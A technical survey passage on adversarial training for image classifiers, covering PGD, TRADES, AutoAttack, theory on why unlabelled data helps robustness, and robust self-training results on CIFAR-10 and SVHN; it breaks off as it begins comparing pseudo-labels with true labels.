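# Adversarial training with unlabelled data, larger networks and ensembles

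## Adversarial training and why it is short of data

An image classifier, nowadays almost always a neural network, assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A network that sorts ordinary photographs very accurately can still misclassify a picture after someone deliberately makes small changes to its pixels, often too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training is a defence against such attacks in which the developer, at every step of training, turns the training pictures into adversarial examples and trains the network on them. Many other defences failed once researchers tried stronger attacks on them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few that had not.

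The weakness of adversarial training is accuracy on new pictures. On the most studied benchmark, the standard adversarially trained network of 2018 correctly classifies 87% of unaltered test pictures but only 44% of attacked ones. Much of the progress since then has come from using more images, bigger networks, or several networks in combination.

### The threat model, the datasets and the networks

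Anyone claiming that a network is robust must specify what the attacker may do. In most of this literature the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (a "white-box" attack), and may change every pixel, but no pixel value by more than a fixed perturbation budget, ε. A colour image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to eight. This is called an ℓ∞ limit, because the ℓ∞ norm measures a perturbation by its largest entry. The limit is a convenient stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, left better measures of visual similarity to future work.

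Two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) give the usual perturbation budgets as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01, roughly 2.5/255, for SVHN in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

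The usual network is a WideResNet, a stack of layers with shortcut connections between them and more channels per layer than the basic design. WRN-d-k denotes a WideResNet with depth d and width factor k, so WRN-28-10 is 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic design. It has 36 million adjustable parameters, and WRN-70-16 has 266 million, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023).

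A network's standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. Ordinary training gives no protection at this budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a WRN-28-10 trained without attacks at 94.78% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy.

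### The min-max objective and the PGD attack

Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to make a loss small. The loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

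Here x is an image, y its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution that images and labels come from, and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation that most raises the loss for a given image and network. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds parameters that keep the average loss low despite these perturbations. If training could bring the loss near zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used to find it.

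Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random perturbation within the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t},\, y)\right)\right)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves each value by a fixed step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range back into it.

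If a red value is 100 in the original image and the budget is 8/255, the value can range from 92 to 108. Suppose earlier steps have raised it to 107 and the gradient there is positive. A step of 2/255 moves it to 109, a perturbation of 9/255, which is over the budget, so the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient were negative, the step would move the value to 105 and the projection would leave it there. Each step updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in this way. The values must also stay between 0 and 255, so one that starts at 252 can rise by only 3.

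In training, the developer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each, computes the loss on the perturbed images and updates the parameters to reduce it. When an image comes up again, the developer reruns the attack from scratch because the network has changed. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale. Every step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the now common ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

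To check whether such a crude search was good enough, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients.

### TRADES

The min-max objective trains on attacked images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started instead by splitting robust error, the share of images on which an attacker succeeds, into the sum of two parts. Natural error covers the images the network already gets wrong. What they call boundary error covers the images it gets right but that lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed perturbation moves them across.

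Reducing errors on natural inputs can increase errors under attack, as a small example shows. A line is divided into stretches of length ε, and the correct label alternates from one stretch to the next. A classifier that knows every label makes no natural errors, but an attacker who can move each point by up to ε can flip its answer everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can make it worse. The example is contrived, but it rules out any general guarantee that the most accurate classifier is also the most robust.

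Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each kind of error. In the form now common, which Debenedetti and colleagues write out, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

The classification term, L, is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image, and lowering it improves standard accuracy. The stability term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to compare the class probabilities f that the network gives for the clean and perturbed images. The divergence is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they differ more. Lowering the stability term pushes decision boundaries away from the images. PGD finds the perturbation here too, but it has to start from a little random noise because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, where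 its gradient is zero.

The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) controls the trade-off between the two aims. Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while standard accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Their budget was 0.031, slightly below 8/255.

In this loss, the label y appears only in the classification term, so a developer can compute the stability term on any image, labelled or not. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that more unlabelled images would give a better estimate of the stability term.

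### AutoAttack

Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because an attack that finds no harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein found two reasons why PGD can be a weak attack. First, its step size is fixed, and a poor choice leaves the search stuck at a mediocre perturbation. Second, it usually uses cross-entropy as its loss. When the network gives the correct class a probability very near 1, the computed gradient of this loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD without a search direction. One CIFAR-10 network they tested classified 79.67% of test images correctly under an attack based on cross-entropy, but only 41.16% under the same kind of attack with a different loss.

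Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best perturbation found so far. The other two search in quite different ways. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives their results for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

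| Attack | How it searches | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | follows the gradient towards any wrong class | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that rescaling the network's scores does not affect | 44.28% |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | 44.75% |
| Square Attack | tries random changes and sees only the output scores, no gradients | 53.10% |
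| All four together | takes the worst result for each image | 44.04% |

The combined figure is lower than any single one because the attacks succeed on partly different images. The differences are slight on this network but much larger on others. Across 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. One defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become the standard test for image classifiers. Robust accuracies from before 2020 were mostly measured with PGD alone, so they are hard to compare with later ones.

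### The 2018 baseline and what it lacks

Progress since then is usually measured from the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2018. RobustBench lists it as a WRN-34-10 with 87.14% standard accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The original paper reported 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy was about two points lower under AutoAttack, the stronger test, so the conjecture about gradient-based attacks held up fairly well for this network.

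Zhang and colleagues propose separating the errors a network makes without any attack from those it makes only under attack. This network misclassifies 12.86% of test images without any attack and a further 43.10% only when they are attacked. Most of its errors therefore come from instability and have little to do with recognising what is in the picture. Uesato and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the PGD figures.

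Uesato and colleagues report that the network's accuracy is close to 100% on attacked training images but 46% on attacked test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the same gap over the course of training. Their wide residual network eventually fit the attacked CIFAR-10 training set completely but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, compared with about 87% on clean ones. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, accuracy on attacked training and test images stayed close together, and robust accuracy reached about 90%.

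So the optimisation succeeds on the 50,000 training images, but the result does not carry over to new ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard network robustly, and they proved for a simple statistical model that robust classification can require far more examples than ordinary classification. In their experiments on SVHN, too, standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy as the training set grew. These results don't prove that a shortage of data is the only problem with CIFAR-10, but without such a shortage it is hard to explain a near-perfect fit to the training set alongside 47% on the test set.

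Extra data is therefore the best-known remedy. Because labels are expensive, researchers turned to unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found consistent gains on two image benchmarks, and later work replaced collected images with ones sampled from a generative model. Another remedy is to increase the network's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can represent. A boundary that stays away from every training image has to bend more than one that only separates the classes, and Mądry and colleagues saw very small networks fail under PGD training and predict a single class for every image. Some developers also combine several networks in an ensemble, or use additional networks to guide the training of one. As of April 2026, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, from a WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson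 and colleagues trained with 300 million generated images.

Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024) object in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* that techniques using additional data, larger networks or ensembles "do not examine the learning patterns" of the network and so cannot adapt the training to those patterns.

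## Why unlabelled data can stand in for labelled data

In 2019 four research groups independently argued that most of the extra examples adversarial training needs can be unlabelled. Three of the groups proved this for the statistical model in which Schmidt and colleagues had first shown that robust classification can take far more examples than ordinary classification. The model is much simpler than any collection of photographs, but researchers can use it to calculate how many labelled and unlabelled examples each task needs.

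### The Gaussian model

The model has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, which a learner sees as the class mean μ, with the sign of its class y, plus random noise z:

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Inputs from class +1 scatter around μ and inputs from class −1 around −μ, with noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Schmidt and colleagues set the length of μ to √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and σ controls how much the two classes overlap.

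The learner does not know μ and has to estimate it. The simplest way is to flip the sign of every example from class −1 and take the average:

$$\hat{w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad \text{prediction} = \operatorname{sign}(\hat{w}\cdot x)$$

Each product yx equals μ plus noise, and averaging n of them shrinks the noise by a factor of √n.

Both error rates depend on the margin m = μ·ŵ/(σ‖ŵ‖), the number of noise standard deviations between an average input and the decision boundary. The standard error is Q(m), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds m. An attacker with budget ε reduces the margin most by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers it by at most ε√d/σ. Each change may be tiny compared with the noise, but the d changes add up because they all push the same way, while the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels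 out.

### The gap between standard and robust accuracy

In the original version of the model, with σ at most a constant times d^(1/4), one labelled example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. Schmidt and colleagues proved that reaching a robust error of 1% takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and that no learning method can reduce this number by more than a factor of about log d. The gap between these sample sizes therefore grows with the number of input coordinates, d. The lower-bound proof needs only one fixed perturbation per class, so an attacker can cause the failure without ever seeing the classifier.

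Carmon and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, rescale the model using n₀, the number of labelled examples that gives useful standard accuracy. They set σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) and keep ε below ½. The numbers of examples needed then depend mainly on ε²√(d/n₀).

Suppose that d = 10⁹, n₀ = 10 and ε = 0.4. Then √(d/n₀) is 10,000 and ε²√(d/n₀) is 1,600. The noise has a standard deviation of about 316 per coordinate, so a shift of 0.4 is invisible in any one of them, yet the whole attack can reduce the margin by 40. A classifier that knew μ exactly would have a margin of 100 and could easily afford the loss. For the averaging classifier the margin is approximately

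$$m \approx \frac{100}{\sqrt{1 + 100{,}000/n}}$$

With ten examples it is about 1, which gives a standard error of about 16% and no protection at all. The noise in ŵ is then a hundred times as long as the part that points along μ, and the attacker exploits those noisy weights. The margin only passes 40 at around 19,000 examples. The theorems give more cautious figures:

| Training data | Guarantee | General condition |
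|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled | standard error of at most 1/3 | n ≥ n₀ |
| 96 labelled or fewer | robust error of about 1/2 or more, for any learner | n ≤ n₀ · ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d) |
| 64,000 labelled | robust error of at most 0.1% | n ≥ n₀ · 4ε²√(d/n₀) |
| 10 labelled and 4.6 million unlabelled | robust error of at most 0.1% | n ≥ n₀ and ñ ≥ n₀ · 288ε²√(d/n₀) |

Here n is the number of labelled examples, ñ is the number of unlabelled examples, and the error rates are averages over the random draw of the training data. A robust error of one half is useless, because a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves it. The theorems do not cover training sets with between 96 and 64,000 labelled examples.

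The guarantees of success also assume that ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a universal constant that Carmon and colleagues do not specify. We therefore cannot confirm from the theorems alone that 1,600 is large enough, although the approximate margins suggest it is.

### How self-training closes the gap

The last row of the table comes from self-training, which has three steps in this model:

1. Average the labelled examples to get a first classifier, ŵ.
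2. Give each unlabelled input x̃ the pseudo-label ỹ = sign(ŵ·x̃).
3. Average the products ỹx̃ over all the unlabelled inputs to get the final classifier.

The first classifier has no robustness to pass on, but it doesn't need any. Its only job is to label inputs that nobody has attacked, and it gets those right more often than wrong. Substituting x̃ = yμ + z into the third step gives

$$\hat{w}_{\text{final}} = \gamma\mu + \frac{1}{\tilde{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde{n}} \tilde{y}_i z_i, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde{n}} \tilde{y}_i y_i$$

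Every correct pseudo-label adds a copy of μ to the sum and every wrong one subtracts a copy, so γ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. With a standard error of at most 1/3, γ should be at least 1/3. The proof uses a lower bound of 1/6, to allow for samples with more wrong pseudo-labels than expected. Multiplying μ by 1/6 does no harm, because the prediction depends only on the direction of the weights.

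The noise then has to average out, but it is not independent of the pseudo-labels, because the noise in each input helped to determine that input's pseudo-label. However, the pseudo-label depends on the input only through its component along ŵ. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and averages out just as it would with true labels. A crude bound is enough for the remaining direction. As the number of unlabelled inputs grows, the final classifier turns towards μ, and its robust error falls to almost zero.

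Self-training needs 6,400 times fewer labels in this example, but the theorem requires 72 times as many inputs (288 instead of 4). A factor of 36 comes from γ, since a signal shrunk to one sixth takes 36 times as many inputs to stand out as well from the noise, and a factor of 2 comes from a loose bound on the noise. The number of inputs actually needed is much lower. The ten-label classifier is right about 84% of the time, which makes γ about 0.68 and an unlabelled input worth nearly half a labelled one. By that calculation, about 137,000 unlabelled inputs could replace 64,000 labelled ones.

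If the first classifier only guessed, γ would be near zero and no amount of unlabelled data would help. Self-training still requires enough labels for standard accuracy, and removes only the need for additional labels to achieve robustness.

### One label is enough when the noise is small

Uesato and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a single labelled example. They assume less noise, with σ at most d^(1/4)/32, so that one example is enough to give a classifier that is right more than 99% of the time. With pseudo-labels from that classifier, a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to ε²√d reduces the robust error to 1% or less with high probability. This matches the fully labelled case up to a constant factor. The constant in their proof is 256 for all but very small values of ε, up to a maximum of ¼. With d = 10⁹ and ε = ¼, about 506,000 unlabelled inputs are needed.

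*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) also uses one label but no pseudo-labels. Its method finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is the leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix. With enough inputs, this direction lies close to the line through μ and −μ. The labelled example then shows which end of the line belongs to class +1. The method handles budgets up to ½, but the number of unlabelled inputs needed for its guarantee is proportional to d, rather than √d as in self-training.

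The eigenvector method shows how much these theorems depend on the assumed data model. In that model, the two classes form clouds on opposite sides of the origin, so the method can find the boundary from the inputs alone and needs labels only to tell which side is which class. Photographs of cats and dogs are not guaranteed to have this structure.

### Separating accuracy from stability

A more general argument starts from a split like the one behind TRADES, between errors that a classifier makes anyway and errors that an attack causes. Zhai and colleagues prove it as an inequality, in which x′ is the perturbed input:

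$$R_{\text{robust}}(f) \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr\big[f(x) \ne y\big]}_{\text{error term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Pr\big[\exists\, x' \text{ within the budget}: f(x') \ne f(x)\big]}_{\text{stability term}}$$

The error term is the standard error. As in the TRADES loss, only this term needs labels, so the stability term can be computed on unlabelled inputs. Uesato and colleagues use the same bound but call the terms classification loss and smoothness loss. TRADES splits the robust error exactly, whereas this sum can exceed it because the stability term also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

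The inequality holds for every classifier and every distribution of data, so it is more general than the Gaussian theorems, but its guarantee is weaker. For the error term, Zhai and colleagues add a standard bound from ordinary learning, which depends on the number of labelled examples and the complexity of the class of classifiers. They do not say how many unlabelled inputs would keep the stability term small on new data. The inequality also does not imply that some classifier makes both terms small at once.

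### An adversary who moves the whole distribution

The fourth group, Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), changed the attacker. In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, the adversary perturbs the distribution of the data as a whole, up to a limit on the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, under a chosen measure of distance between points. The attacker can therefore move some inputs a long way and leave others alone, as long as the average stays within the limit.

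Such an adversary needs a complete data distribution to attack, including labels, which unlabelled inputs lack. Najafi and colleagues therefore give these inputs soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. The training problem then has three layers. The adversary looks for the worst nearby distribution, the soft labels adapt to the current classifier, and the classifier's parameters minimise the resulting loss.

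The parameter λ sets how far the classifier is trusted when assigning those labels. At the negative extreme, each unlabelled input gets the label with the lowest loss under attack, which is close to ordinary pseudo-labelling. At zero, the method averages the loss over all labels, and at the positive extreme it uses the label with the highest loss. Najafi and colleagues call positive values pessimistic and recommend them when the class of classifiers fits the data poorly, because confident pseudo-labels would then mislead training.

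Najafi and colleagues also prove a bound on the true adversarial risk, which holds if the labelled share of the data exceeds a threshold they call the minimum supervision ratio. A developer can lower the threshold by changing the settings, but this loosens the bound. The result applies to much more than Gaussian data, but it gives no simple count of examples like those in the table. They stress that unlabelled data are useless for classification without a prior assumption about how inputs relate to labels, and that a bad assumption can reduce accuracy.

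### What survives without the Gaussian assumption

How many extra examples robustness requires depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with a class template slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for good standard accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 erases any small perturbation, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for standard accuracy. Pixels in the MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step sharply reduced the number of training images needed for robustness, but colour photographs have no comparable shortcut.

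Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, drop all assumptions about the distribution. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a method has to come within a chosen tolerance of a target error, with high probability, whatever distribution the data come from. The number of examples it needs depends on how flexible the class of candidate classifiers is, and two measures of flexibility matter here:

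- VC_U is the largest number of points to which the class can give every combination of labels while keeping each label constant over everything an attacker could turn that point into.
- RS_U relaxes this condition, because the region that has to keep a constant label may differ according to the label. It is never smaller than VC_U and can be arbitrarily larger.

Suppose first that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. The number of labels a fully supervised method needs then grows at least with RS_U. Attias and colleagues show that with unlabelled inputs, the number of labels needs to grow only with VC_U. For some classes VC_U is zero while RS_U is arbitrarily large, so a fixed number of labels is enough where a supervised method would need arbitrarily many. The method is again self-training. It learns an ordinary classifier from the labelled examples, uses it to label the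 other inputs, and gives all the data to a supervised robust learner. It needs about as many unlabelled inputs as the supervised method would need labelled examples. Unlabelled data doesn't reduce the number of labels in this way in ordinary PAC learning, so the benefit is specific to robustness.

The result is weaker when even the best classifier in the class has some robust error, η. The same small number of labels then guarantees an error of only 3η plus the tolerance. Guaranteeing η plus the tolerance takes a number of labels that grows with RS_U, as in the supervised case, and with labels in proportion to VC_U alone, no method can guarantee an error much below 1.5η. Image classifiers are clearly in this situation. If the best network in a class had a robust error of 26%, about the current record on CIFAR-10, the guarantee would permit an error of 78%. The general theory therefore allows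 self-training to do quite badly on images, so the evidence that it works there has to come from experiments.

### When more data hurts

Extra data can also worsen a model's performance on unperturbed inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) train linear classifiers adversarially on Gaussian data and measure their loss on unperturbed test inputs as the training set grows. They use the linear loss −y(w·x) and cap the size of each weight.

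Under these rules, adversarial training gives a feature full weight if its average over the training set, with signs flipped for class −1, is larger than ε in absolute value, and no weight otherwise. For example, a single feature might have mean 1 and noise of standard deviation 2, with ε set to 1.5. With one training example, the feature gets a weight of the right sign about 40% of the time and of the wrong sign about 11% of the time, so the classifier is somewhat useful on average. With 100 examples, the estimated mean is usually close to 1, which is below ε, so training discards the feature more than 99% of the time and the classifier does worse on clean inputs than it did with one example.

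Min and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how ε compares with the class means of the features:

- Against a weak adversary, every additional example lowers the clean loss.
- Against a medium one, with ε just below the means, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the means.
- Against a strong one, with ε above the means, the loss keeps rising once the training set passes a certain size.

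*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares the adversarially trained classifier with an ordinary one trained on the same data. The difference in clean loss grows with every added training example when ε exceeds all the class means, but when ε is smaller, the difference grows at first and eventually shrinks to zero.

These theorems do not measure robust error, so they do not contradict the earlier ones. In the strong regime an attacker can push an average input to the other class's side, so discarding the feature is the right response. The linear loss also keeps falling as margins grow, long after every answer is correct. In the earlier example with d = 10⁹, and with every coordinate of μ equal to 1, the formula of Chen and colleagues implies that the difference in clean loss grows over at least the first 150,000 examples, even though 64,000 are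 enough for the averaging classifier to resist almost every attack.

Min and colleagues find the same effect when they count actual mistakes in a deliberately artificial two-dimensional problem. A large budget pushes the boundary so far from each training point that it ends up on the wrong side of the matching point from the other class. Their experiments use support vector machines, linear regression and simulated Gaussian data. A photograph altered by 8/255 usually remains recognisable, so the strong regime probably doesn't describe an image as a whole. Individual weak features may still fall into it, and a network that learned not to use them would lose some standard accuracy however many images it trained on.

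## Training on pseudo-labelled images

Self-training on photographs follows the same steps as in the Gaussian model, with neural networks in place of averages. Two of the 2019 groups ran the main experiments, working independently on the same datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues call their procedure robust self-training. It starts from a set of labelled images and a set of unlabelled ones:

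1. Train a pseudo-labeller on the labelled images by ordinary training, without attacks.
2. Run it on every unlabelled image x̃ and keep its most probable class as the pseudo-label ỹ.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, by minimising

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S} A(\theta;\,x,y) \;+\; w \sum_{(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})\in \tilde{S}} A(\theta;\,\tilde{x},\tilde{y})$$

Here S is the labelled set, S̃ the pseudo-labelled set, w a weight, and A the loss of any adversarial training method.

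Unlike conventional self-training, which uses one training method throughout, robust self-training uses standard training for the pseudo-labeller and adversarial training for the final network. The pseudo-labeller only has to be accurate on clean images, and adversarial training would reduce that accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the pseudo-labeller, a WRN-28-10, classifies 96.0% of clean test images correctly, compared with 89.7% for the final robust network.

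For A, Carmon and colleagues chose TRADES, with β = 6 and a ten-step PGD attack, so the pseudo-label enters only the classification term.

The weight w compensates for the lower quality of the extra images, which may have wrong labels or show something outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues set w to 0.1 for 50,000 labelled images and 500,000 pseudo-labelled ones, which a classifier had picked out of a large web collection. The two sums then have equal total weight, since 500,000 × 0.1 is 50,000.

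Carmon and colleagues get this weighting from the make-up of each batch. Of its 256 images, 128 come from the 50,000 labelled images and 128 from the 500,000 pseudo-labelled ones, so each labelled image appears ten times as often as each pseudo-labelled one. Over the 39,000 training steps, each labelled image appears about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled one about ten times. If the batches came from a single pool of 550,000 images, only about 23 of the 256 would have human labels. The run needs about twice the computation of 100 passes through the labelled set alone, and it took 28 hours on four graphics processors. For SVHN, where the extra images come from the dataset itself, they used a single pool, which corresponds to w = 1.

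Uesato and colleagues reach the same balance differently. Their large batches contain 512 labelled and 4,096 unlabelled images, and they average the loss within each group before adding the two averages. Each unlabelled image in a batch therefore counts one eighth as much as a labelled one. With 200,000 unlabelled images, each one is used in training twice as often as each labelled image, but the two groups still have equal influence.

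### Fixed and online targets

Uesato and colleagues call their approach unsupervised adversarial training. It comes in two forms, which differ in what the network should predict for an attacked image that has no label. The first uses fixed targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fixed}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, \hat{y}(x)\big)\right]$$

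Here ŷ(x) is a pseudo-label from a separate network, trained without attacks, and L is the usual cross-entropy loss. This is robust self-training with the min-max objective in place of TRADES. The second form uses online targets and has no pseudo-labeller:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{online}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\hat{\theta}}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

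The target is the network's own current prediction for the clean image, so it changes during training. The symbol θ̂ stands for a copy of the current parameters that the gradient calculation treats as constant. Without the copy, training could reduce the loss by making the clean prediction uninformative, because a network that gives the same answer for every image has a divergence of zero. When Uesato and colleagues trained without the copy, the network learned to spread its probability evenly over all classes for the unlabelled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Carmon and colleagues tried a similar loss with and without the copy and found no difference, so the collapse probably depends on other training settings.

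Both forms add the unsupervised loss to the ordinary adversarial loss on the labelled images. A combined version, UAT++, applies both forms of the unsupervised loss to every image, with a weight of 5 on the online term. It uses one perturbation for both to save time.

Uesato and colleagues compared the two forms on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and on SVHN with 1,000. The two performed about equally well when there were few unlabelled images. With many, fixed targets were clearly better on CIFAR-10, but there was little difference on SVHN. UAT++ did better than either form alone.

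Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixed targets work better because a network under adversarial training never becomes very accurate on clean images, so its own predictions are worse targets than those of an ordinary network. However, online targets are not affected by a bad pseudo-labeller. They also limit how closely the network fits the training set. Robust accuracy on the training images came close to 100% with fixed targets alone but stayed below 80% in runs that included the online loss.

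### The gains on CIFAR-10

Carmon and colleagues' network, trained with the 500,000 extra images, reached a robust accuracy of 62.5% under their strongest attack, a PGD search with 40 steps and five random restarts that they had tuned against this network. The published TRADES network reached 55.4% under the same attack. Carmon and colleagues' network also had a higher standard accuracy, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%.

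The TRADES network is a little larger than the WRN-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues used, so the comparison slightly understates the effect of the extra data. They also trained a WRN-28-10 on the labelled images alone, using the TRADES settings and keeping the version that did best on validation images. It reached 54.1%, so the extra images added about eight points for the same network.

Ordinary self-training on the same images and pseudo-labels produced a standard accuracy of 96.4%, slightly above that of the pseudo-labeller, but a robust accuracy of 0%. The additional images therefore improve robustness only by helping adversarial training generalise to new images.

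A gain measured with attacks could disappear under a better attack, so Carmon and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, a method with a guarantee. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no perturbation below a certain size can change it. For training, Carmon and colleagues replaced the PGD perturbation in the stability term with random noise. With the extra images, the share of test images with a guaranteed correct answer for every perturbation up to 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and standard accuracy rose from 77.9% to 80.7%.

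Uesato and colleagues used UAT++ and 200,000 extra images to train a network of the same depth as the TRADES one. Its lead over TRADES depended heavily on the attack used to test it. Under a simple 20-step attack, its robust accuracy was five points higher, 62.18% to 57.11%. Under MultiTargeted, which runs a separate PGD search towards each wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class, the lead shrank to 0.8 points, 53.35% to 52.58%. Robust accuracy was low even on the training images, which suggests that the network was too small for the larger dataset. A much deeper network, WRN-106-8, reached 56.30% under MultiTargeted.

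RobustBench later tested the best network from each group with AutoAttack:

| Attack | Robust self-training, WRN-28-10 | UAT++, WRN-106-8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 63.1% | 63.65% |
| Strongest attack in the original paper | 62.5% | 56.30% |
| AutoAttack | 59.53% | 56.03% |

The two networks look equally robust under the weak attack, but the smaller one's robust accuracy is 3.5 points higher under AutoAttack. MultiTargeted had already found almost all the adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds, whereas the tuned PGD attack of Carmon and colleagues had overestimated robust accuracy by about three points. We can't tell from the table which training loss is better, because the groups also used different batch sizes and selected different extra images. Carmon and colleagues declined to draw a conclusion about the losses for the same reason.

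### Pseudo-labels compared with true labels

CIFAR-10 has no further labelled images, so these experiments cannot show what 500,000 human labels would have added. To measure how much pseudo-labels hurt performance, both groups hid the labels of images that had them. Each group could then train one network on pseudo-labels for those images and another on the true labels.

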